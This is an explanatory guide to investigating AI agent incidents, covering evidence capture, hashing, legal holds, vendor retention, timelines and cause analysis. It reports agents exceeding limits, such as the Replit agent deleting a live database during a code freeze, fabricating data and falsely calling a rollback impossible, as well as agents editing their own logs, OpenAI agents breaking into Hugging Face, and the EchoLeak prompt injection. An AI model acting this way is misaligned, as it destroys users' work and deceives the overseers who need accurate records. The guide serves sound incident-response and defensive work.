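Ezell and colleagues ask for the most from developers. Their list includes change logs for each model version, training methods and the code around the model, along with settings needed to reconstruct the incident, such as the random seed. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They note that some facts exist only on the user's side, such as which accounts the user connected and which cookies the browser accepted. A developer's log may consist of browser snapshots that don't show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.

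*Beyond Predictable Paths*, published in September 2026, combines contributions from 23 experts. Its scheme covers agents that an attacker has compromised and adds three things to the list from Ezell and colleagues: everything the agent read from and wrote to memory, the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, and the messages between agents. It also separates what the design allowed from what happened. For example, an agent may have had twelve tools and used two, or may have acted without waiting for the required approval. This distinction is just as useful when there was no attacker, and according to the paper, its description of the agent could also be used for such incidents. However, the scheme is preliminary, and contributors did not necessarily endorse every part of it.

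The scheme lists the authentication tokens an agent used, but storing working tokens with the evidence could lead to a second incident. For most purposes, it is enough to record which token was used, who created it and what it allowed.

The Coalition for Secure AI bases its list of log fields on monitoring, so it chooses fields that a program can record automatically for every request: time, identity, prompt, output, model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and a session number that links entries across systems. It also includes response time and the amount of text processed, which help to detect attacks but rarely explain an error such as a wrong pension fee. The list omits reasoning text and memory contents, although the framework elsewhere recommends keeping a history of system prompts and logging the outside systems that the AI used.

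None of the lists has a separate entry for approval records. The closest entry is "effective autonomy" in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, meaning how far the agent actually acted without a human. This is a serious gap for unauthorised actions, because the main question is whether somebody approved them. Staff should save any approval they find, or note where they looked if they find none.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

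Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual computer, gave it a series of tasks and copied the whole disk after each one. They compared each copy with the previous one to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted. They also read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it stores data.

The most useful evidence left on the disk was the session transcript, which recorded the user's messages, the model's replies and each tool call with its arguments, result and time. The disk also held memory files, files that users had sent, the history of scheduled tasks and backup copies of old configurations. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript and removed it from the index, so investigators could still read it. The transcript often preserved the earlier contents of files the agent had read or edited, but it did not capture changes that a person made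 to those files directly.

The disk did not contain the context the model received. Investigators can approximate it from memory files, configuration backups and the transcript, but these may have changed since the incident. The transcript marks where the software summarised a long conversation, which would help to test Summer Yue's explanation that her instruction disappeared during such a summary.

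OpenClaw's records did not always include the model's full reasoning. OpenClaw stores whatever the model's supplier returns, and several suppliers return a summary plus an encrypted version that the customer can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Google model informative, but they warn that even the visible reasoning may leave out what shaped an answer.

Some records are kept only briefly. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so restarting the agent the next afternoon to investigate an incident may erase the log of it. OpenClaw's register of the helper agents it has started can lose entries after an hour.

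Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. They did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test how long the evidence lasts. Other products may keep less evidence. They compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, in which investigators recovered no structured record of tool calls. A customer of a hosted assistant has no disk to examine and depends on what the vendor exports.

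### Logs that the agent can change

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the record of its own actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. In all four, the file access controls ran with the same privileges as the component that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that component may also get past the controls.

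An agent can damage its records without a motive. An assistant asked to free up disk space may delete old logs because they are large. Agents can also falsify records. According to AI Investigations, the coding agent in the Replit case fabricated some records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what an attacker did.

The remedy is to record events somewhere the agent cannot access. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the actions of groups of agents, makes this its first requirement. For the accounting firm, the mail service's own log meets this requirement as long as the assistant has no administrator rights on that service, but the assistant's activity history may not meet it.

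A log is worth keeping even if the agent could have changed it, because comparing it with other records can reveal missing or altered entries. In OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript may mean that someone altered the transcript. This check is possible only while the runtime log exists. If the assistant's history shows no email to the lender but the mail service's records show one, the firm should rely on the mail service's records and find out why the history is incomplete.

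An explanation the agent writes afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it is new output, not a record of the event. If the session already contains one, it belongs in the file as an exhibit.

### The capture procedure

Ordinary digital forensics already has standards for much of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun name NIST's Special Publication 800-86 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27037, and say that these need additions for prompts, retrieved documents and tool records. They propose collecting AI evidence in order of volatility, meaning how quickly it disappears. Their order has nine layers:

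1. memory in the AI chips
2. the assembled context
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the server's working memory
5. logs of requests and answers
6. the document collection
7. stored tool records and agent memory
8. the model itself
9. its training data

They describe the workflow built on this order as a first scaffold that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations.

An organisation that only uses AI can seldom reach the first four layers or the last two. AI Investigations gives a more practical order that also includes things outside the computer, such as published posts and the memories of witnesses. Once the harm has stopped, a firm could combine the two as follows:

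1. **Open an evidence log.** A plain text file will do. Each entry gives the time, who did what, and why. Logging in to the vendor's console counts as an action, because it leaves a trace that somebody may later mistake for part of the incident.
2. **Stop automatic deletion.** This covers expiring staff chats, trash folders and scheduled clean-ups. Ask the vendor the same day to preserve its records for a named account and period.
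3. **Save the live session.** Export it if the product allows this, before anyone types another message into it.
4. **Copy what changes next.** This means the agent's memory, settings, permissions, system instructions and the documents it used, each with its version or date.
5. **Export the logs of the systems acted on.** Take a period well before and after the event, since an earlier action may turn out to matter.
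6. **Save what recipients saw.** For an email, this is the message with its full technical headers and attachments. For a web page, it is a copy with the address and time.
7. **Collect written accounts.** The person who used the agent and anyone who saw the result should write separately, before they compare notes or read the agent's explanation.
8. **Compute a hash of every file, then lock the originals away.** Investigators work from copies.

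If two people are available, one can do step 2 while the other starts on step 3.

An export is better than a screenshot because it usually keeps exact times, session numbers, tool replies and text that did not fit on the screen, and investigators can search it. Screenshots may be the only option in a product without an export function, and they can also show how an answer looked to a customer, including whether a warning was hidden behind a small link, which is easy to miss in an export. Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw's transcript can contain tool details and reasoning that the user never saw, so the transcript can't prove what the user knew.

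Times need a common standard because the records come from different places. Suppose the Harcourt email went out in October. The manager's laptop in London shows 17.58, the mail server, which uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), shows 16.58, and the vendor's log in California shows 09.58. Someone who overlooks the time zones will mistake one event for three. The evidence log should list every time in UTC, with the original time beside it. Clocks on different machines can also be a few seconds or minutes apart, which matters when investigators need to know whether an approval came before the action.

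Chain of custody is the record of who has held each item. An entry might read: "Item 4, assistant session, exported from the administrator's console by the operations manager at 18.42 UTC on 9 October; hash recorded; stored in the restricted incident folder; copy given to outside counsel at 08.15 UTC on 10 October." Without this record, the firm may have to persuade a court or a client that nobody edited the file after it was exported.

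Few people should be able to open the folder. No AI assistant should have access to it, including the one under investigation. The person whose instruction led to the incident should not be able to change anything in it. The forty managers may need to know what happened, but they do not need access to the other client's accounts.

### How a hash reveals a changed file

A hash is a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always gives 64 characters, whether the file holds one sentence or a million emails. The same contents always give the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Here is the result for a text file with one sentence in it, before and after somebody adds a full stop:

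| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c |

Suppose the pension administrator exports the conversation in which the chatbot quoted £25 and writes the file's hash in the evidence log. Six months later a lawyer computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the contents haven't changed since the day of the export. They won't match if someone has changed £25 to £150. The free, built-in commands for computing the hash are *sha256sum* on Linux and *Get-FileHash* in Windows PowerShell.

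A hash mismatch does not show what changed or who changed it, and it may be innocent, because opening a spreadsheet and saving it again can alter the file without any visible change. A match shows that nobody has altered the export since it was hashed, but not that the export was accurate in the first place. A person who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can hide a change, but emailing the list of hashes to an outside lawyer on the first day makes that much harder.

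Software can apply the same idea to a log as it grows. Each entry includes a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry breaks the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested an agent log of this kind that also used a secret key. Its checker caught all 500 attempts at tampering, which included changed, deleted, reordered and forged entries. The logs had only ten entries each, and the simulated attacker did not know the key, so the results may not hold for an agent that can read it. The deletion test removed entries from the middle of the log and did not cover removing them from the end, which leaves a shorter chain that still looks intact.

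A hash chain alone can't prevent someone from deleting the whole log or substituting a new one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots that language models control, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more recent history could vanish unnoticed. For high-risk uses, the paper suggests a deposit after every privileged action. A firm that buys its assistant can't build this itself, but it can ask the vendor whether customers or the agent can alter the activity log.

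### Legal hold and privilege

A legal hold is an instruction to suspend routine deletion of material that may be needed in a dispute or inquiry. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues, once a dispute is reasonably likely. In the Harcourt case, a complaint from the second client is foreseeable on the first evening. The rules vary by jurisdiction, so a lawyer should decide when to issue the hold and what it covers.

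The hold has to list AI records explicitly, because staff who know not to delete emails may not think of a chat history as a document. It should cover the assistant's sessions and memory, its settings, earlier versions of the documents it searched, and the messages responders send one another. The hold also needs to prevent software from deleting records. An assistant with permission to tidy folders can delete held material without anyone noticing, so the administrator should remove that permission.

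A hold inside the firm does not bind the vendor, so the firm needs to send the vendor a separate preservation request and ask it to pass the request to the model developer. If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer, the lawyer can advise whether a contract or a court order would help.

Legal privilege protects certain confidential communications with lawyers from disclosure. AI Investigations recommends bringing in counsel early when the harm is significant, because privilege affects how people write everything that follows. But an existing log generally does not become privileged when somebody forwards it to a lawyer. The evidence log should therefore be factual and fit for an opponent to read, with entries such as "Exported session at 18.42 UTC". Views on fault and legal risk, such as "I think we are liable", belong in a separate exchange with counsel. Nobody should paste that exchange into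 an AI assistant, because doing so would create another record with another supplier and could weaken the claim to confidentiality.

### How long suppliers keep records

Most business products reach a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. What the model developer keeps depends on the API's terms, which change often. These were the published terms in November 2026 for two large developers:

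| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers on standard terms | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | No more than 30 days in most cases, and possibly not at all; 30 days for the most capable models |
| Stored sessions of agents that the developer hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Files in temporary containers where an agent runs code | Until the container expires | Up to 30 days |
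| Prompts and answers under a zero-retention agreement | Nothing after the request, with exceptions | Nothing after the answer, except for the most capable models and flagged content |

Under OpenAI's terms, some ways of calling a model store the response for at least 30 days by default, in addition to the monitoring log, while others store only the log. Customers of a finished product rarely know which the vendor chose. Data that an agent sends to another company's tools falls under that company's terms.

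Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long the company keeps API customers' data. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives deletion within 30 days as the standard, while the more recent *API and data retention* states that by default the company does not retain conversation content. The exception is a group of its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of retention since 9 June 2026, even for most customers who had agreed with Anthropic on no retention. If the company's safety systems flag content, it may keep that content for up to two years.

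Anthropic keeps some records from its other products for six years. These include the activity feed for organisations that use its Compliance API and, by default, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on staff computers. It is worth checking which product the firm has before assuming that everything disappears in a month.

Zero retention appeals to firms with confidential data, but it leaves less evidence after an incident. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. The customer's own log, or the vendor's, may then be the only copy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging on retention, so a firm that changes its model may also change what evidence exists.

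Developers keep these short-term logs mainly to detect misuse, and a customer should not assume it can get a copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation opens. They also suggest longer periods for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. A customer cannot count on either unless its contract requires it. The pension administrator learned of the wrong fee after eleven days, so a developer with a 30-day log would delete its record of the first conversations within another nineteen. If the complaint had taken six weeks, that record would already have been gone, so the administrator needs its own record of what the chatbot told its customers.

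### Privacy and the six-month minimum

The more complete a log is, the more personal data it contains. A full record of the Harcourt session includes the manager's emails and both clients' files, so the evidence folder holds another copy of the papers the firm should not have sent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws, an organisation may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* treats balancing this principle against thorough logging as an unsolved research problem.

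Still, some measures reduce the conflict considerably. A firm can keep the full content of all sessions for a short period and basic details (time, account, tool, recipient) for longer. When an incident occurs, it can suspend deletion for only the relevant sessions and dates. *Beyond Predictable Paths* accepts a version number in place of a full copy of a document or memory file, as long as the agent can't write to it and earlier versions remain available. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only what an investigation requires.

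Ezell and colleagues suggest disclosing redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller ones to investigators who need them. Redaction changes a file's hash, so the firm should store the original securely and give the redacted copy its own entry in the evidence log. When the matter closes, someone has to end the hold and delete what the firm no longer has a reason to keep. People forget to do this, and the leftover files become a liability.

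The EU's AI Act also requires automatic logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions, and organisations must keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)). These duties are not yet in force. *Beyond Predictable Paths* reports that recent amendments have deferred the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. Even then, they would probably not apply to the accounting firm's assistant or the pension chatbot.

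According to the paper, keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory gradually, and the early logs may be gone before anyone recognises the pattern. The Act also doesn't prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, so a firm could keep its logs for the full period and still lack the entry it needs.

The objection is persuasive for harm that takes years to discover, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a pension customer who relied on a wrong figure may not notice the error until years later. But keeping every prompt for that long would put a great deal of personal data at risk for the sake of rare cases. A reasonable compromise is to keep the AI system's answers to clients for as long as the firm keeps its other correspondence with them, and to delete other records sooner.

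### A minimum set for a small firm

A ten-person firm with an off-the-shelf assistant can't capture the full context or the model's settings, and it should not spend the first evening after an incident trying. Staff should always use the firm's account, because the firm may otherwise depend on an employee to hand over the chat history from a personal one. Before any incident, the administrator should turn on the mail and document logs, check how long they are kept, and try the assistant's export function once.

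Staff also need to know not to delete embarrassing conversations, because the firm may be unable to recover them later. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for example, a chat deleted on an individual plan disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days.

After an incident, the firm should save:

- the whole conversation, exported or, failing that, in screenshots that overlap so that nothing is missing between them;
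- the email, document or answer exactly as the recipient got it;
- the mail, database or payment log from a day before the event to the present;
- the assistant's settings page, with the model name, connected accounts, permissions, custom instructions and saved memories;
- the documents the assistant used, in the version it used;
- the approval, or a note that nobody could find one;
- a one-page account from the person who gave the instruction;
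- the vendor's reference number for the preservation request.

One person puts the evidence in a restricted folder, computes a hash of each file, and keeps a text file of who did what and when, with times in UTC. The firm then sends the list of hashes to its lawyer or another trusted person outside the firm.

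## Reconstructing what happened and why

In the Harcourt case, the mail log, the assistant's session and the manager's one-page account each cover part of the event, in different formats and time zones. The investigator has to combine them into a single timeline before asking why each step led to the next.

### One timeline from several records

The timeline can be a spreadsheet with one row per event and four columns: the time in UTC, what happened, which item of evidence supports it, and how certain it is.

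The best starting point is the records of the system the agent acted on, because the agent usually can't edit them. The mail server's entry at 16.58 is a fixed point. The investigator then adds the tool calls from the assistant's session, matching them to the mail log by a message number or other shared identifier. Matching by time alone is risky when an agent makes several requests a second. If both logs contain the same event, the difference between its two recorded times shows how far apart the clocks are. The investigator adds people's accounts last, usually as a range of times. A manager in London who remembers giving the instruction "just before six" in October means roughly 16.45 to 17.00 UTC.

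Each row then gets one of three labels. An event is *established* if a record the agent could not have changed supports it, or if two independent sources agree. It is *inferred* if the evidence points to it but no record shows it directly. In that case, the row should give the reasoning. It is *unknown* if somebody looked and found nothing. Unknown events stay in the table, because otherwise readers will assume nothing happened in the gap.

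| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.56 | The manager asks for the Harcourt papers | Session export and the manager's account | Established |
| 16.57 | The assistant opens nine files, two of them another client's | Session export and document store log | Established |
| 16.57 | The assistant takes the lender's address from an old thread | It opened the thread, and the address appears nowhere else it looked | Inferred |
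| Before 16.58 | Nobody approves the email | The manager denies approving it, and the firm finds no approval record | Inferred, until the vendor confirms that the product would have recorded an approval |
| 16.58 | The mail server accepts the email with nine attachments | Mail log | Established |
| After 16.58 | The lender may have opened the files | None yet | Unknown |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to reconstruct events on a far larger scale after AI agents broke into part of its systems in July 2026. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, in about 6,280 groups. The company matched the agents' logs, where it could recover them, to those of its platform. It gives the start and end to the minute, but writes "we believe" when it says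 the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test that OpenAI had set them.

That caution was sensible, because the evaluator METR later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. If a timeline records actions separately from motives, investigators can revise their account of the motive without changing the sequence of actions.

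Sometimes another organisation holds the missing rows of the timeline. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven the agents. OpenAI had been investigating from its side. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An accounting firm is in a similar position with its AI assistant's vendor, so it should exchange timelines with the vendor early.

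### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for tracing the sequence of events to its causes. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single culprit. They divide the causes in this chain into three kinds.

**System factors** are features of the AI system that stay the same from one use to the next, including its training data, the feedback it received, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. A fault in one of these can cause a class of incidents, so one useful test is whether other customers using the same version have seen the same behaviour.

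**Contextual factors** are specific to the incident: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. Examples include the vague instruction about the Harcourt papers and the outdated price list behind the pension chatbot's £25 figure.

**Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent carried out the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use the word "cognitive" for convenience and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors, which come last in the chain.

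The four cognitive errors would leave different traces in the Harcourt session. If the assistant never opened the page with the other client's name, the error was in observation. If it listed that name but treated the two clients as one, the error was in understanding. If its plan included the option of asking the manager but it sent the email anyway, that points to an error in decision-making. If it selected the right seven files but attached nine, the error was in execution.

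| Kind of cause | Evidence that would test it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System | System prompt, change notes, scaffolding logs, training documentation, reports from other customers | Vendor and model developer |
| Contextual | The user's instruction, retrieved documents, tool permissions, tool errors, the state of each tool before and after | Mostly the user organisation |
| Cognitive | Reasoning text, answers and tool calls, compared with what the context contained | Whoever has the session record |

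A firm without its vendor's logs can therefore test contextual causes fairly well but can hardly test system causes. This biases investigators, who will tend to blame vague instructions and old documents because those are what they can examine. Investigators who report "no system cause found" should note whether anyone was able to look for one.

Ezell and colleagues run into this difficulty in their worked example, EchoLeak. This weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot made it possible to extract confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden instructions anyway. Public information does not show which happened, and each possibility would need a different fix.

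The framework's three headings leave out supervision and the organisation's own processes, though one of the aviation schemes behind it has a separate level for each. An investigator can use them to record that the assistant had more access than it needed, but not that the partner connected it to forty mailboxes without a review. A user organisation should add a fourth heading for its own decisions. The headings also overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a cause wherever it best helps someone find a remedy.

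### The Replit deletion

The July 2025 database deletion on the Replit platform is a good case for practising this kind of reconstruction, because much of it happened in public and a surprising amount of what people believe about it came from the agent.

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was vibe coding an application on Replit, which means he described what he wanted to a coding agent and it wrote the code. The agent used two of Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin called the product addictive on 17 July. The next day he complained that it was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He then found that it had deleted his live database, although he had imposed a code freeze, an instruction not to change any code without permission.

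Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces several of them. Lemkin asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", and it agreed that it had. It listed the losses as records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to score the severity, it gave 95 out of 100.

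The AI agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Sorting the agent's statements by what supports them gives a mixed result:

| What the agent wrote | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data | Established |
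| It broke explicit instructions | Lemkin says the same, but did not publish his full prompts | Probably true |
| It deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | News reports repeat the figures, with no sign of a separate count | Unconfirmed |
| It destroyed months of work | Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week, though some of the data may have been older | Doubtful |
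| A rollback was impossible | The rollback worked | False |
| It panicked | None | Untestable |

Of the agent's false statements, the one about recovery could have done the most damage. SaaStr writes that it nearly prevented the data from being recovered. The correct answer was available elsewhere. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described rollback as covering database changes, and Masad said that users could restore a whole project with one click. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account.

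Some published records of the case are still wrong. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss" and describes the fake data as an attempt to cover up the deletion. In The Register's account, however, the complaints about fake data came before the deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* notes that the claim about rollback was incorrect but still lists "significant data loss". Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* says the agent denied the deletion, but in the replies that Lemkin posted, the agent admitted the deletion and said he could not undo it.

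Under the framework, the main system factor is that the freeze existed only as text. SaaStr writes that Replit's design offered no way to enforce one. The best-supported contextual factor is the agent's access to live data. SaaStr had not realised that the preview and development versions of its application shared a database, and Masad's first remedy was to separate development from production.

The cognitive errors are much less certain. The agent said it panicked when database queries came back empty. If they did, it may have misread the empty results as a fault and then chosen a destructive way to fix it. Testing this would require the sequence of commands and the agent's context at that moment, which Lemkin did not publish. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether his warnings were still in the context when the agent ran the command. It is also unclear whether all the warnings were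 about the code freeze. SaaStr ties eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, while The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people.

So the public evidence explains fairly well how the deletion was possible, and leaves open why the agent did it.

### The agent's explanation as a lead

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the software sends the model the question together with whatever remains of the conversation, and the model writes a reply that fits that text. The conversation doesn't contain the computation that produced the earlier action. The model's explanation may still be correct, just as a stranger's guess from the same transcript might be. But an explanation such as "I panicked" is not better supported just because it came from the agent. Language models learn from human accounts of mistakes, many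 of which describe people panicking.

The wording of the question matters too. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent only had to agree. It would have been better to ask the agent to list its last ten commands and what each returned, because someone could compare that answer with a log.

An agent's explanation can also reappear in other evidence. SaaStr's account repeats what the agent said about the panic and the empty queries, and a reader who found these claims both there and in the agent's replies might mistake one source for two.

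The agent's explanation can still guide the investigation. If the agent mentions empty queries, the investigator knows which log entries to look for. The investigator lists each statement with the name of someone who can check it, and enters none in the timeline as established on the agent's word alone. The same applies to the PocketOS agent's written "confession".

Investigators who want to question the agent further should do so in a copy of the session, after securing the evidence and removing the agent's access to live systems. It helps to ask the same neutral question in several fresh copies. Contradictions between the answers are a strong sign of guesswork, but even matching answers may only repeat the same plausible story.

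Reasoning text that the model wrote before the action is better evidence, because that text was part of the model's input when it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. In the Harcourt session, investigators could learn a good deal about how the assistant had interpreted the request from a line such as "the lender will need these before Thursday" just before the send command.

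A model's written reasoning has serious limits as evidence, though. Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model for what it writes there can teach it to hide undesirable behaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A revealing line in the reasoning is therefore worth following up, but investigators can conclude very little from not finding one.

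### Running the incident again

A rerun tests whether the suspected causes are enough to produce the behaviour. One attempt is nearly useless because the output varies, so the investigator has to repeat the task many times under the same conditions and count the results:

1. Restore the same model version, settings, instructions, documents and memory in an isolated copy.
2. Replace each live tool with a dummy that returns the recorded replies. The dummy email tool notes what the agent tried to send and sends nothing.
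3. Decide beforehand what counts as a recurrence, for example any attempt to email a client file to an outside address.
4. Start every run from the same restored state, so that nothing carries over from the one before.
5. Count the recurrences and report them with the number of runs.

Suppose the assistant does nothing wrong in 50 runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the highest rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large.

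| Runs without a recurrence | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Fifty clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%. If the firm's forty managers make 200 such requests a month, twelve emails a month could be wrong. The 6% bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the software reuses a stored answer or fixes the random seed, the fifty runs may provide no more evidence than one.

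The test conditions matter even more than the number of runs. If the vendor has replaced the model since the incident, the test measures the new model. The result helps the firm decide whether to restart the assistant, but it is little evidence of why the old model sent the email. Ezell and colleagues note that a faithful reconstruction may require the developer's scaffolding code and deeper access to the model than customers get. Most firms will therefore have to ask the vendor to do the runs, and should ask for the settings and the number of runs as well as the conclusion.

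Reruns are most informative when the investigator changes one thing at a time. Suppose the assistant emails the files in 12 of 50 runs, and in none of 50 after someone removes the old thread containing the lender's address. If the thread made no difference and the true rate were still 24%, a second set with no failures would happen about once in a million tries, so the thread almost certainly matters. If the first set had produced only 2 failures, the second would have had none about 13% of the time even if the thread made no difference, and the firm would need many more runs to tell whether it did.

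Even a clear result shows only that the thread can lead to the email under test conditions, so the timeline also has to show that the assistant opened the thread that day.

### Using AI to investigate

Hugging Face's July investigation is the best-documented example of responders using AI to analyse an AI incident. Hugging Face says it ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents helped to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

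Hugging Face first tried using leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and according to Hugging Face the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

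Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an incident. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, agrees and adds that a procedure for requesting exceptions does not replace a fallback model the team has tested. This advice is sound for a company that expects attacks. An accounting firm investigating a misdirected email has no attack code to submit, so a model is less likely to refuse its requests, but the firm has the same reason to avoid sending client files to another supplier.

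The "hours instead of days" figure is the company's own estimate, and its disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis. SANS also tells responders to prepare for hallucinated artifacts, which are items a model has made up that look like evidence. An investigator using AI should therefore require a specific log line as a reference for every proposed timeline entry, and a person should read that line in the log before marking the entry as established. The model should work on a copy of the logs and have no tools that can send or change anything, because hidden instructions in the logs could affect it too.

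For one Harcourt session, reading the transcript is quicker than setting any of this up. AI becomes worthwhile when the firm has to search forty mailboxes for emails whose attachments name more than one client.

### "AI error" and "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let a tool called Kiro make changes, reportedly with an operator's permissions and no required review by a colleague.

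Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It said the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and denied that the second outage had happened.

This last argument is strong on prevention. Narrower permissions would have stopped the outage whoever or whatever issued the command, and Amazon could change them at once. But the permissions only explain why the tool was able to delete the system, not why it reportedly did, and Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did. The OECD's automatically written entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), puts too much weight on the tool's autonomous actions by treating them as central, and it repeats the disputed count of two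 outages.

A second dispute followed in March over outages in Amazon's online shop. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". But in the same statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. The old wiki page is a contextual factor, the bad inference a cognitive error, and the missing safeguard an organisational decision. The engineer's trust in the advice is a human error much like the one at Meta. Because the tool's wrong advice was part of this chain, the cause seems related to AI, even if the missing safeguard was the most important thing to fix.

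Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, adds that an internal Amazon document originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting about the outages. Early drafts are often wrong, so the deletion does not prove a cover-up. But an investigator who removes a cause from a report should keep the draft and record the evidence that ruled the cause out.

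People sometimes blame themselves. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who lost a website's live database when Anthropic's Claude Code, working from a faulty set-up on a new laptop, treated the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Most parties have more to lose by admitting fault. A company that sells an AI tool has a commercial reason to blame user error, and a firm that gave the tool too much access has a similar reason to blame the AI.

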